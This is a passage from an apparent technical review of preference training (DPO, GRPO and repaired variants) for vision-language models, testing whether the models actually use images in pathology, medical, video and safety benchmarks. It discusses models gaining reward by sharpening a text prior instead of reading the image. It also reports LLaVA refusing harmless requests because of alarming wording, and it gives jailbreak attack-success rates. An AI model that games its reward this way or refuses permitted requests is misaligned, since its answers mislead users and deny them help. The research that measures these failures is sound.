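| PathGen-LLaVA | no | 39.53 | 36.83 | +2.70 | 1.69 |
| LLaVA-Med | no | 32.92 | 32.90 | +0.02 | 0.01 |
| Patho-R1 | yes | 41.67 | 39.75 | +1.92 | 1.33 |
| MedVLM-R1 | yes | 27.39 | 27.94 | −0.55 | 0.00 |

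The slide adds less than 4 points to the accuracy of every model in the table. Some of the blind accuracy may come from memory rather than general knowledge, because several published models trained on data that overlap with CleanSlide's sources. Some questions, such as those about staging or treatment, also cannot be answered from the tissue. Pathologists who reviewed a sample of the questions taken from older benchmarks estimated that 82 per cent of them need the slide, with an interval of 63 to 96 per cent.

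The screening distorts some scores, because which questions remain can depend on the mistakes a model makes when it answers blind, without the slide. Qwen3-VL-8B was one of the three models whose blind answers were used to screen level B, and its blind score there is only 3.06 per cent. With the slide it scores 22.06 per cent, which is worse than guessing, yet its EWA of 4.32 is the highest of any published model on CleanSlide.

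#### A small gain can hide many changed answers

A model can react to the slide even when the two scores differ little. Patho-R1 belonged to the panel that selected level C, so it got all of those questions wrong without the slide. With the slide, it answers 16.03 per cent of them correctly, or about 400 questions, but its net gain across the whole of level B is only about 260. If the blind runs used the same prompts, Patho-R1 must have got at least 140 questions wrong with the slide that it had got right without it. It reacts to the slide but gains little from it, which is a different fault from giving identical answers, as seen on CAMELYON16.

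*From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026) followed the same medical questions through several training stages and found a similar pattern. After supervised fine-tuning, the image began to help on many questions and stopped helping on many others, but average accuracy changed little.

### Does rewarding the final answer sharpen the prior?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can increase its reward for final answers by sharpening its language prior, which might explain the low EWA of models trained with reinforcement learning. This is possible in principle. Suppose necrosis is absent on 70 per cent of slides, and a model answers "absent" 70 per cent of the time whatever the slide shows. Its sampled answers are correct in $0.7^2+0.3^2=58$ per cent of cases. If it learns always to answer "absent", it is correct in 70 per cent, so its reward rises by 12 points although it still ignores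 the slide.

CleanSlide would not detect this change, because it counts the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. That option is "absent" before and after training, so the model scores 70 per cent each time, with or without the slide. The blind score would rise only if training changed which answer the prior favours. This scoring method may also disadvantage reasoning models, if it takes their answer before they write out their reasoning.

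The CleanSlide results do not show a clear difference between the two kinds of training either. LLaVA-Med, which had no reinforcement learning, gains no more from the slide than MedVLM-R1 does. Results also vary with the questions. On BCNB, a separate set of 7,274 questions about breast cancer slides, the slide raises MedVLM-R1's score by 4.81 points but lowers Patho-R1's by 1.20.

A better test is to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) gave 400 medical questions to a base model and two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. Neither version was significantly better than the base model in accuracy or in its use of the image. The version trained on images scored 54.8 per cent without an image, the highest such score of any model tested, as expected from a stronger prior. But the margin of error at that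 sample size is about 5 points, and removing the image made no statistically clear difference to any of the models. The same version scored 48.8 per cent when the images were shuffled between questions. A model that ignored the image should do equally well with a wrong image and with none, so the 6-point gap is weak evidence that this version was using the images.

In *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility*, standard GRPO barely changed accuracy on 2,000 questions, so there was little improvement that a sharper prior could explain. That explanation remains plausible but untested for the pathology models.

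Preference training does not always make a model ignore its images. EAGLE, a pathology model aligned with preference optimisation, scores 55.64 per cent on BCNB with the slide and 42.81 per cent without it. Its EWA of 12.48 is the highest of the eleven models tested, ahead of the Pair-DPO model's 11.16. Without a blind test of EAGLE from before its preference training, it is unclear whether that training produced the gain from seeing the slide or only preserved it.

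### DPO on medical questions and reports

A broader medical benchmark allows comparison with earlier versions of the models. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used nine variants of DPO to train LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, which both have about seven billion parameters. They sampled 10,000 instructions from each model's original training data and used them for both the preference pairs and a supervised fine-tuning baseline. The baseline matters because further training on medical answers might help even without rejected answers.

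The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on three sets of questions about radiology and pathology images. The chosen answer is the reference answer except in IRPO, and "+ NLL" adds a supervised term that raises the probability of the reference:

| Training | What the model learns to reject | LLaVA-Med | HuatuoGPT-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.7 | 49.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 41.0 | 51.9 |
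| Text-Hallu | The reference answer with errors added by GPT-4o | 41.3 | 53.2 |
| Text-Hallu + NLL | The same | 42.0 | 51.7 |
| Text-Noise | The model's own answer to a noisy image | 39.0 | 51.1 |
| Text-Noise + NLL | The same | 40.6 | 52.4 |
| IRPO | Of 20 sampled answers, the one least like the reference (the most similar is chosen) | 39.0 | 52.7 |
| Image-Noise | The reference answer on a noisy image | 40.0 | 49.6 |
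| Image-ROI | The reference answer with noise over the relevant region | 41.0 | 52.4 |
| mDPO | The reference answer on a cropped image, and the model's own answer to that image | 41.9 | 50.9 |
| MMedPO | The reference answer with noise over the relevant region, and an answer by GPT-4o | 40.1 | 51.8 |

All nine variants improved on the untrained model, but only three beat supervised fine-tuning on LLaVA-Med and four on HuatuoGPT-Vision. Text-Hallu alone beat it on both, by 0.3 and 1.3 points respectively. Kim and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent benefit of DPO may come from additional training. The losses that compare images gave no consistent advantage here.

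They also had a language model compare image captions and chest X-ray reports with references. Completeness is the share of reference statements that the output supports, and contradiction is the share that it contradicts. Image-Noise cut LLaVA-Med's contradictions in captions from 19.56 to 9.35 per cent, but also lowered completeness from 9.11 to 8.22. A caption that makes fewer claims contradicts fewer statements, so this may be the same trade-off as with the object-hallucination scores described earlier. Text-Hallu improved both measures, lowering contradictions to 13.93 per cent and raising completeness to 12.22. In chest X-ray reports, however, its completeness dropped from 15.83 to 11.02 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning caused almost the same drop, so the shared training data are a more likely cause than the preference loss.

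#### What the experts saw

Two experts rated how badly four versions of LLaVA-Med misread the images in 40 captioning cases and 40 reports. They counted an error as severe if it could compromise a diagnosis, and as minor if it did not substantially change the clinical meaning. The figures are percentages of cases, and two of the report rows fall one case short of 100:

| Version | Captions: no error | Minor | Severe | Reports: no error | Minor | Severe |
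|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.0 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 82.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0 | 15.0 | 85.0 | 5.0 | 17.5 | 77.5 |
| Text-Hallu | 20.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 35.0 | 57.5 |
| MMedPO | 15.0 | 17.5 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 35.0 | 60.0 |

Kim and colleagues stress that DPO mostly turned severe errors into minor ones, and the best model, Text-Hallu, still made severe errors in 20 of 40 captions. But the ratings also show an advantage over supervised fine-tuning that did not appear in the question-answering scores. The supervised model made severe errors in 34 captions, a difference too large to attribute to chance. In the reports, Text-Hallu made severe errors in 23 and the supervised model in 31, which is weaker evidence of an advantage.

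A model could make fewer severe errors because it reads images better or because it writes more vaguely. In the reports, the experts noted a lack of anatomical detail, such as "right lung" for "right lower lobe", in 9 of the untrained model's cases and 22 of Text-Hallu's. But the supervised model had 24 such cases and still made many more severe errors than Text-Hallu, so vagueness alone doesn't explain Text-Hallu's improvement. In the captions, Text-Hallu mistook the type of image less often than the untrained model (5 cases against 11) but misidentified anatomy more often (11 against 6).

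The researchers then created 10,000 new pairs based on the errors the experts found. GPT-4o changed one detail of the answer, such as "right" to "left", and kept the length and tone the same. The rejected images were real images that differed in the same detail. LLaVA-Med's accuracy rose to 45.4–45.6 per cent, whether the loss compared answers, images or both. The best earlier variant had reached 42.0 per cent.

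Three different losses gave nearly the same result, so the choice of data seems to have mattered more than the choice of loss. However, the comparison lacks a supervised run on the new examples, which the researchers selected by searching for terms such as "CT" and "right". Further training on such examples might have helped even without rejected answers.

#### Closed and open questions

Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues, who found that medical pairs can teach a model to copy the length of the references, also report accuracies from before and after DPO. On closed questions, DPO raised accuracy in all four comparisons. On open questions it lowered accuracy in three of the four:

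| Model | Question set | Closed: before, % | After DPO, % | Open: before, % | After DPO, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | SLAKE | 70.33 | 79.40 | 47.49 | 55.38 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | VQA-RAD | 68.58 | 71.65 | 40.53 | 39.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | SLAKE | 76.64 | 82.41 | 56.24 | 50.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | VQA-RAD | 64.75 | 67.43 | 40.00 | 38.94 |

Closed questions are easier to guess, so a model that had only become better at guessing would show roughly this pattern. A model that had learned to judge a finding named in the question, but not to name one unprompted, would show roughly the same pattern. Running the closed questions with blank images before and after DPO would help to distinguish these explanations.

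### Video in the wrong order

*Investigating and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Temporal Inconsistency* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on video tasks before and after DPO, using inputs that contradict the prior. Its benchmark, TemRobBench, is built from 562 instructional videos and 1,686 questions about the order of events.

In one kind of question, the researchers rearrange the clips so that, for example, someone arranges the separated wires before stripping the insulation. The four options include the correct answer, which is the order in the edited video, and what the researchers call the shortcut answer, which is the usual order. In the other kind, the video is intact but the prompt lists the events in a misleading order, and the shortcut answer is the order given in the prompt. The flip rate is the share of originally correct answers that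 change to the shortcut answer after the edit.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67.1 to 16.8 per cent when the clips were out of order, and its flip rate was 82.3 per cent. Random guessing would give 25 per cent on both measures, so GPT-4o was following the usual order rather than guessing. Misleading text lowered its accuracy less, from 83.6 to 57.9 per cent, with a flip rate of 19.0 per cent. The score on unedited videos probably overstates how well models follow events, because the usual order is the correct answer there.

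Small edits caused the most shortcuts. The flip rate was close to 100 per cent when the researchers swapped only two neighbouring events, and lower when they shuffled the events more heavily. The models may detect a badly scrambled video but treat a nearly normal one as normal.

To screen out lucky guesses, Liang and colleagues ask each question four times with the options in different places and count it as correct only if the model is right at least three times. They compared two models before and after ordinary DPO, and after their own method, PanoDPO:

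| Model | Training | Reordered video: flip rate, % | Repeated accuracy, % | Misleading text: flip rate, % | Repeated accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-7B | Before DPO | 72.2 | 8.8 | 60.3 | 11.7 |
| | DPO | 69.4 | 9.6 | 58.8 | 12.2 |
| | PanoDPO | 55.5 | 16.6 | 50.3 | 15.3 |
| LLaVA-Hound-7B | Before DPO | 60.3 | 0.7 | 42.6 | 1.4 |
| | DPO | 61.2 | 0.9 | 41.8 | 1.7 |
| | PanoDPO | 56.4 | 8.9 | 18.4 | 5.3 |

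Before preference training, both models took the shortcuts instead of following the order of events, and ordinary DPO hardly changed that. Over the same training, LLaVA-OV's scores on three general video benchmarks rose slightly, by 0.6 to 1.0 points.

LLaVA-OV provides better evidence than LLaVA-Hound. Random guessing would be right at least three times out of four on 5.1 per cent of questions, and LLaVA-Hound scored well below that both before and after DPO. A model that always picks the same option letter would score zero, because the correct option changes position. LLaVA-Hound's flip rate may therefore partly reflect a tendency to pick certain letters rather than a learned bias towards the usual order.

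PanoDPO adds terms that compare intact videos with altered ones and plain questions with misleading ones. It reduced the shortcuts, though its training used shuffled frames and misleading text much like those in the test. Even after this training, more than half of LLaVA-OV's originally correct answers changed when the clips were out of order.

### Harmless images and alarming words

In safety, ignoring the image can make a model refuse harmless requests. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to take "these items" from the Mexican border to the United States. The assistant should refuse if the picture shows drugs but help if the picture shows a suitcase.

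The researchers took ten unsafe requests that LLaVA had handled correctly and replaced each image with a harmless one. The model then wrongly treated half of the requests as dangerous. The researchers call this modality cheating, because the wording leads the model to disregard the image.

This is evidence only about LLaVA before safety preference training, because the researchers did not repeat the swap afterwards. They tested only ten requests, so the true failure rate could be anywhere between about 20 and 80 per cent.

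They then trained LLaVA on MMSafe-PO, a dataset of 5,667 requests with images. They made it from an existing text dataset by replacing a named thing in each request with a picture of it. Ordinary DPO raised the share of test-set responses that GPT-4V judged safe from 61.5 to 82.2 per cent. Their own method, blind preference optimisation (BPO), which also trains the model to reject the answer it gives without the image, raised the share to 89.1 per cent.

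These scores say little about whether the model looks at the picture, since a model that refused everything would be perfectly safe by this measure. A second benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, separates attacks that use images from attacks that use text alone:

| Attack success, % (lower is better) | LLaVA | DPO | BPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 77.1 | 75.6 | 58.0 |
| Average of three kinds of attack with images | 63.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 |

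BPO outperforms DPO on this benchmark only on the text-only attacks. The two methods do about equally well on attacks with images, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that BPO works by making the model attend to the picture. When Li and colleagues trained on the blind pairs alone, the share of safe responses on their own test was 61.1 per cent, about the same as before training. BPO also compares two different answers to the same image, so the model can still use the text shortcut.

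The right test would be to swap in harmless images on a few hundred requests and run all three models on them. If DPO or BPO taught the model to refuse certain phrases, it would refuse more of these harmless requests after training than before.

### Where the comparison is missing

Among these domains, only video has a test of ordinary DPO that alters the input and includes the model from before training. Pathology has this comparison for Pair-DPO and for mDPO with edited slides, as described earlier, but not for the published models trained with reinforcement learning. The medical DPO benchmark compares models before and after training, but its main results always include the image. In safety, the only image-swap test was done before preference training.

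## Comparisons of DPO with repaired objectives

If a supposed cause produces a failure, removing it should remove the failure. Several groups have therefore changed the DPO loss or its training data to remove a supposed cause, and compared the result with plain DPO. The comparison is informative only if the repair changes little else. The repaired version can also score higher than plain DPO because of extra supervised training, a larger effective $\beta$, a poorly tuned baseline or shorter answers.

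### mDPO's reward anchor

The mDPO loss adds two terms to DPO. The image term, which compares one answer on an intact and a cropped image, targets unconditional preference. The reward anchor targets likelihood displacement. Write $h^+$ and $h^-$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. The anchor is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=-\log\sigma(h^+-\delta)$$

Wang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0. The anchor then pushes up the chosen answer's probability with a weight of $\sigma(-h^+)$, which is 0.5 at a reward of 0 and 0.12 at a reward of 2. This encourages a positive chosen reward but doesn't guarantee one, although Wang and colleagues describe the anchor as forcing the reward to be positive. In the earlier example of displacement, the chosen reward was −0.5 and the margin was 3.3. These values give the DPO term a weight of 0.036 and the anchor a weight of 0.62, so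 the anchor would probably reverse the fall in the chosen answer's probability.

The anchor does not make the model use the image, because the model can also lower the anchor loss by raising the probability of the chosen answer's style on every image. The anchor's gradient is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer, scaled by a weight that changes during training. At the start of training, the DPO term and the anchor together push the chosen answer's probability up twice as hard as they push the rejected answer's down.

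Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-v1.0-3B with each term alone and with both:

| Loss | MMHalBench score (higher is better) | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench CHAIRs, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 0.56 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 0.53 | 40.3 |
| DPO and image term | 2.50 | 0.48 | 34.3 |
| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 0.42 | 27.0 |

The image term helped more than the anchor, which supports the view that unused images were the larger problem. Together, the two terms raised the MMHalBench score by 0.68, more than twice the sum of their separate gains, possibly because the image term is also relative. The model can satisfy it by making the answer less likely on both images, as long as the probability falls further on the crop, and the anchor discourages this. But Wang and colleagues do not report the probabilities of the chosen answers, so we cannot confirm from the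 scores that the anchor worked by stopping displacement.

Adding two more anchors, for three in total, raised CHAIRs from 27.0 to 34.7 per cent. The new anchors push the rejected answer's reward and the chosen answer's reward on the cropped image below zero.

#### Fewer claims or better claims

The 2024 results show a clear improvement, but one model, Bunny, also lost coverage. On AMBER, the share of Bunny's descriptions with a hallucination fell from 64.9 per cent before preference training to 58.9 per cent with DPO and 37.7 per cent with mDPO. Coverage fell from 75.6 per cent to 74.1 per cent with DPO and 67.4 per cent with mDPO, so some of Bunny's improvement may come from naming fewer objects.

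The results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B are better evidence, because naming fewer real objects cannot explain mDPO's improvement over the original model. The hallucination rate on AMBER was 34.7 per cent before training, 34.5 after DPO and 24.5 after mDPO. Coverage of real objects rose slightly, from 51.8 per cent before training to 52.4 after mDPO.

On MMHalBench, half of Bunny's gain from using mDPO instead of DPO comes from the 12 of 96 questions that contain a false premise about the image. The average score on these questions rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. The model may have learned to check the premise against the image, or it may have become more likely to deny that something is there. Asking the same questions about images in which the premise is true would distinguish these explanations. In a human evaluation on this benchmark, experts rated mDPO's answer as good as or better than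 DPO's on 89 per cent of questions.

### ACPO's scaling of the rejected reward

ACPO reduces the rejected answer's part in the loss once the margin reaches a target. As *ACPO* defines it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(h^+-\alpha h^-),\qquad \alpha=\text{clip}\left(\frac{h^+-\delta\,(|y^+|+|y^-|)}{h^-},\ 0.3,\ 0.95\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and $\delta$ is 0.1, so the target margin grows by 0.1 for every token in the two answers. $\alpha$ is a constant in the gradient computation. The paper's theoretical formula limits $\alpha$ to between 0 and 1, but the experiments used the narrower range above.

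Suppose two ten-token answers have a target margin of 2. If the chosen reward is 0.5 and the rejected reward is −3, DPO's margin is 3.5 and its weight is 0.03. ACPO sets $\alpha$ to 0.5, which reduces its margin to 2 and raises the weight to 0.12. It then pushes the chosen answer up about four times as hard as DPO would. It also pushes the rejected answer down about twice as hard, because $\alpha$ halves the weight on that answer only to 0.06. ACPO therefore shifts the balance towards the chosen answer, but it also delays saturation.

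For two 100-token answers, the target margin is 20, where the pair's weight is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so the pair has practically no influence by the time $\alpha$ starts to fall. This matters less if the training code computes one $\alpha$ per batch, as the researchers describe, because other pairs in the batch could then lower $\alpha$ for pairs with small margins.

The formula also behaves oddly when the rejected answer has become more likely than it was under the reference model. With a chosen reward of 1, a rejected reward of 0.5 and a target of 2, it gives −2, which clipping raises to 0.3. The rejected answer then gets the weakest push, even though the pair is far below its target. The analysis covers only negative rejected rewards, which the researchers expect for most of training.

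#### Results on POPE

The researchers trained two sizes of InternVL3 with ACPO, DPO and four other variants. DPO-Shift scales the rejected reward by a constant, here 0.95. IPO replaces the DPO loss with a squared one, SimPO drops the reference model, and β-DPO adjusts $\beta$ for each batch. The table gives their scores on POPE:

| Training | InternVL3-14B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 88.48 | 88.80 |
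| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| IPO | 88.71 | 85.57 |
| SimPO | 87.81 | 83.26 |
| β-DPO | 87.23 | 79.99 |
| DPO-Shift | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 |

Ordinary DPO lowered both models' scores, while ACPO raised them slightly above their starting values. ACPO with $\alpha$ fixed at 1 is ordinary DPO, so the two methods differ in only one part of the loss. With a fixed target instead of the length-based one, ACPO kept 70 per cent of its gain over DPO on POPE, but its score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, fell from 0.830 to 0.808.

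Stopping DPO early might produce the same gains as ACPO. DPO's chosen reward began to fall about a tenth of the way through training, so a checkpoint from before the fall might have kept more of the original model's ability. Comparing ACPO with that checkpoint would show whether the new loss improves on training with DPO for less time. The researchers found ACPO's gains over DPO on the main hallucination tests to be statistically significant, but their bootstrap measures uncertainty over test questions, not variation between training runs.

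The training data are private, so outsiders cannot check how far style or authorship distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. This uncertainty also affects a second evaluation, in which Google's Gemini compared the models' outputs and preferred ACPO's. The researchers instructed Gemini to consider similarity to the chosen answers, as well as visual grounding and hallucinations. A model that keeps assigning high probability to the chosen answers will tend to imitate their style, and could be preferred for that similarity without reading the image better. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and checked that average lengths were comparable, so order and length are unlikely to explain Gemini's preference.

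### CW-DPO's cooling weight

CW-DPO also scales the rejected reward, but by how likely the model still finds the rejected answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(h^+-w\,h^-),\qquad w=\sigma\left(\frac{\bar\ell-\ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the rejected answer's average log-probability per token. The defaults are $\ell_{\text{floor}}=-3$ and $\tau=1$, so a rejected answer with $\bar\ell=-5$ gets a cooling weight of 0.12. If that answer's reward is −4 and the chosen answer's reward is 0.2, DPO has a margin of 4.2 and a gradient weight of 0.015, while CW-DPO has a margin of 0.68 and a gradient weight of 0.34. CW-DPO therefore pushes the chosen answer up 23 times as hard as DPO would and the rejected answer down 2.7 times as hard. Like ACPO, it changes both the balance between the two answers and the point at which a pair saturates.

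#### The contradiction in the first stage

Before this loss, CW-DPO has a supervised stage that also includes wrong captions. In their 2025 preprint, Zhang and colleagues add this penalty to the usual loss on correct captions:

$$\lambda\max(0,\ C-N),\qquad N=-\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid m,q)\ \text{averaged over the batch}$$

With the defaults of $C=4$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the penalty is 0.2 when $N=2$ and zero when $N=10$. A small $N$ means a likely caption, so the formula penalises wrong captions for being too likely, although its stated purpose is to protect them from suppression. To protect them, the penalty would have to be $\lambda\max(0,\ N-C)$.

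The CVPR 2026 version of *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues) keeps both the formula and the explanation. If the code follows the formula, the first stage already trains the model against wrong captions, and the higher entropy observed during this stage needs a different explanation.

#### What produced the gains

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B mainly on image captions and averaged the results over five runs. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human ones. NoCaps tests captions of objects that are missing from COCO, and MMMU asks questions from university subjects:

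| Training | COCO CIDEr | NoCaps CIDEr | MMMU, % | MMBench, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128.8 | 116.2 | 70.2 | 84.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 136.5 | 120.4 | 71.8 | 86.2 |
| DPO | 136.9 | 118.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| OPA-DPO | 138.5 | 121.3 | 73.1 | 87.2 |
| CW-DPO | 142.6 | 123.6 | 74.6 | 89.6 |

Plain DPO scored below supervised fine-tuning on NoCaps, MMMU and MMBench, and slightly above it on COCO. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to excessive pressure against easy rejected answers. CW-DPO scored highest on all four benchmarks, but none of them alters or removes the image, so its gains do not show that the model relies more on the image.

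The ablation in both the preprint and the CVPR version suggests that the cooling weight matters less than the first stage or the filtering of very easy rejected answers. The preprint's abstract nevertheless calls the cooling weight the primary driver of the gains, a claim missing from the CVPR abstract. Replacing the cooling weight with a constant lowered COCO CIDEr by only 1.1, to 141.5, while removing the first stage lowered it by 5.0 and keeping the very easy rejected answers lowered it by 5.2. The first stage with no preference training afterwards reached 140.7, 3.8 above DPO.

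The constant that replaced the cooling weight was "e.g., 0.7 or 1.0". At 1.0 the loss is plain DPO, but at 0.7 it still weakens the push against rejected answers. The performance of plain DPO after the first stage is also uncertain. Both versions report 137.2 for DPO starting from the modified supervised stage, but the preprint elsewhere gives the same score for DPO after ordinary fine-tuning. If the first description is correct, plain DPO undid most of the first stage's gain, but if the second is correct, the score does not isolate the effect of the loss.

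Two other explanations for CW-DPO's lead over DPO look weaker. The lead did not require high-quality rejected captions from GPT-4o, since it was 5.4 points with those captions and 5.3 with rejected captions from the model's own beam search. Tuning the new settings also explains little. The researchers varied them on the COCO test set itself, which favours CW-DPO, but even the worst setting scored 141.5. A fair comparison would also search over $\beta$ and the learning rate for plain DPO.

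CW-DPO has a smaller lead over Focal-DPO, a stronger baseline that gives easy pairs less weight in the whole loss. In the preprint's test, Focal-DPO followed the same modified first stage and scored 140.5, which is 2.1 points less than CW-DPO.

### DA-DPO's difficulty weights

DA-DPO uses the normalised difficulty scores described earlier, $\hat g_C$ from CLIP and $\hat g_L$ from LLaVA, to scale each pair's margin:

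$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\hat\beta M),\qquad \hat\beta=1+\frac{a_C\,\hat g_C+a_L\,\hat g_L}{a_C+a_L}$$

Here $a_C$ and $a_L$ are the shares of training pairs on which CLIP and LLaVA rank the chosen answer higher. The factor $\hat\beta$ runs from 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest.

DA-DPO gives easy pairs more weight early in training and less weight later, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as giving them less weight. The size of the loss's slope with respect to $M$ is $\hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta M)$. At a margin of 0, it is 1.0 for the easiest pairs and 0.5 for the hardest. The two are equal at a margin of about 0.88, and at a margin of 2 they are 0.04 and 0.12.

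The results include two general tests of visual question answering, GQA and SEED-Bench. All figures are percentages, and the 7B and 13B models are LLaVA-v1.5:

| Model | Training | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 36.4 | 51.0 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| | DPO | 35.7 | 58.4 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| | DA-DPO | 28.0 | 57.4 | 59.8 | 64.8 |
| 13B | None | 33.9 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
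| | DPO | 45.7 | 61.9 | 60.9 | 53.5 |
| | DA-DPO | 32.2 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 70.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 75.8 |
| | DPO | 59.0 | 66.5 | 55.0 | 73.7 |
| | DA-DPO | 51.8 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 75.6 |

DPO lowered the models' general ability scores, and DA-DPO recovered much of the loss but not all of it. All three models also hallucinated less with DA-DPO than with DPO. Coverage was 1 to 3 points lower with DA-DPO, so somewhat shorter descriptions may explain part of the reduction in hallucination.

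A larger effective $\beta$ could explain some of the rest. The base $\beta$ is 0.2, and DA-DPO's difficulty factor raises it to between 0.2 and 0.4. A model trained with a larger $\beta$ reaches the same margin with less movement from its reference, so it should keep more of its general ability whether or not the pairs are ranked by difficulty. The baseline for the 7B model also came from another project's released weights, so the two training runs may differ in other ways.

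Some of the researchers' tests fit this explanation. The 7B model scored 63.8 per cent on SEED-Bench when difficulty was measured with CLIP alone and 64.3 with LLaVA alone, against 57.8 with DPO. The two difficulty rankings are almost unrelated, yet they helped about equally. Removing the easiest 10 to 50 per cent of pairs and training with ordinary DPO lowered the score to between 50.3 and 52.2. However, using a larger CLIP model with the same LLaVA scores gave only 56.2, so the ranking may matter, or results may vary a lot between runs. Training with a constant factor of 1.5, and again with the difficulty scores shuffled between pairs, would show whether the ranking matters.

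DA-DPO's advantage over DPO was smaller with 10,000 pairs from another dataset, VLFeedback. It scored 60.3 on GQA against DPO's 59.8, and lowered CHAIRs only from 49.0 to 48.3 per cent.

### Harder pairs and replayed samples

Another option is to keep the DPO loss and change the training data. *S2H-DPO* (Shukla, Jandial and Ross, 2026) applies the plain DPO loss to questions about several images, with 20,000 pairs at each of three levels. At level 1, the question names the image to look at. At level 2, the model must compare named images, for example to judge whether two people are related or to add up the objects in different pictures. At level 3, it must first find the right image, as in "Caption the image containing a peacock".

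The levels differ in how easily a model could identify the chosen answer from text alone. In the level 2 kinship questions, the answers are always the same two sentences, one for yes and one for no. If each is correct equally often, always preferring one cannot lower the average loss, so the model must use the images to do so.

At level 3, the chosen answer is a detailed caption of the peacock picture, and the rejected one comes from asking another model to caption all the images. The chosen answer nearly always mentions the object named in the question, while the rejected one tends to describe several pictures or stay generic. A text-only model could often tell them apart, even though the questions are harder to answer from scratch. The researchers also discard the quarter of pairs whose answers are most similar, which probably makes the text cues stronger.

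Shukla and colleagues report that their method outperforms MIA-DPO on multi-image tests, with the largest lead on the harder tasks. MIA-DPO is an earlier method that trains only on level 1. Single-image performance stayed about the same as the original model's. But the higher levels add new tasks as well as difficulty, so the comparison cannot show that the difficulty itself caused the gain.

*VL-Rethinker* and *Skywork R1V2* both use the corresponding repair for zero-advantage groups in GRPO, the replay of stored answers described earlier. Replay favours answers with advantages of large magnitude. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. Replay therefore favours rare successes on hard questions and rare mistakes on easy ones.

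Replay could help a model that ignores the image. In the earlier X-ray example, the model answers "left" 95 per cent of the time. A rare "right" receives a large positive advantage when it is correct and a large negative one when it is wrong. Replaying both cases strengthens a training signal that the model can satisfy only by reading the scan. But replay does not check whether an answer needed the image, so it also strengthens text-only solutions where the text gives the answer away. The accuracy gains reported earlier for the 7B model could reflect either effect or both.

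### Which repairs change one thing

mDPO's runs with a single added term and ACPO's comparison with $\alpha=1$ come closest to isolating a cause:

| Repair | What changes compared with the ordinary method | Closest test of a single change |
|---|---|---|
| mDPO | An image comparison and extra supervised pressure on the chosen answer | Each term alone, on the same data |
| ACPO | The balance between the two answers and the point of saturation | $\alpha$ fixed at 1, on the same data |
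| CW-DPO | The supervised stage, the filtering of easy pairs, the balance and the point of saturation | A constant in place of the cooling weight |
| DA-DPO | The relative weight of pairs and the effective $\beta$ | None that holds the average $\beta$ fixed |
| S2H-DPO | The tasks, their difficulty and the text cues | Level 1 alone against all levels, which still changes the tasks |
| Sample replay | The number of useful answers per batch and the mix of questions | Removing zero-advantage groups without replay |

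Even the cleaner comparisons give only indirect evidence of why plain DPO fails. If adding an image term improves scores, that is evidence that plain DPO left visual information unused, but the image-swap test described earlier would check this more directly. ACPO preserves the chosen reward and improves POPE scores, but other effects of the new loss could explain the improvement.

### Tests by other groups

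Results from other groups are a useful check, because developers have more reason to tune their own method than the ones they compare it with. In the FIRE-MPO study, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues compared mDPO with DPO on medical questions and reports. On HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, mDPO averaged 64.82 and DPO 64.46. On Qwen3-VL-4B, mDPO averaged 63.87 and DPO 62.73. mDPO scored higher on both models, but by much less than its original results would suggest. In the medical benchmark by Kim and colleagues, mDPO beat supervised fine-tuning on one model and trailed it on the other.

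These tests do not contradict the original results, because the medical tasks are different. Short answers about a finding give the model fewer chances to mention objects that are not there, the error that mDPO reduced for photographs. A random crop may also remove nothing relevant to the question, or nearly everything, and neither kind of crop teaches the model to distinguish one finding from another.

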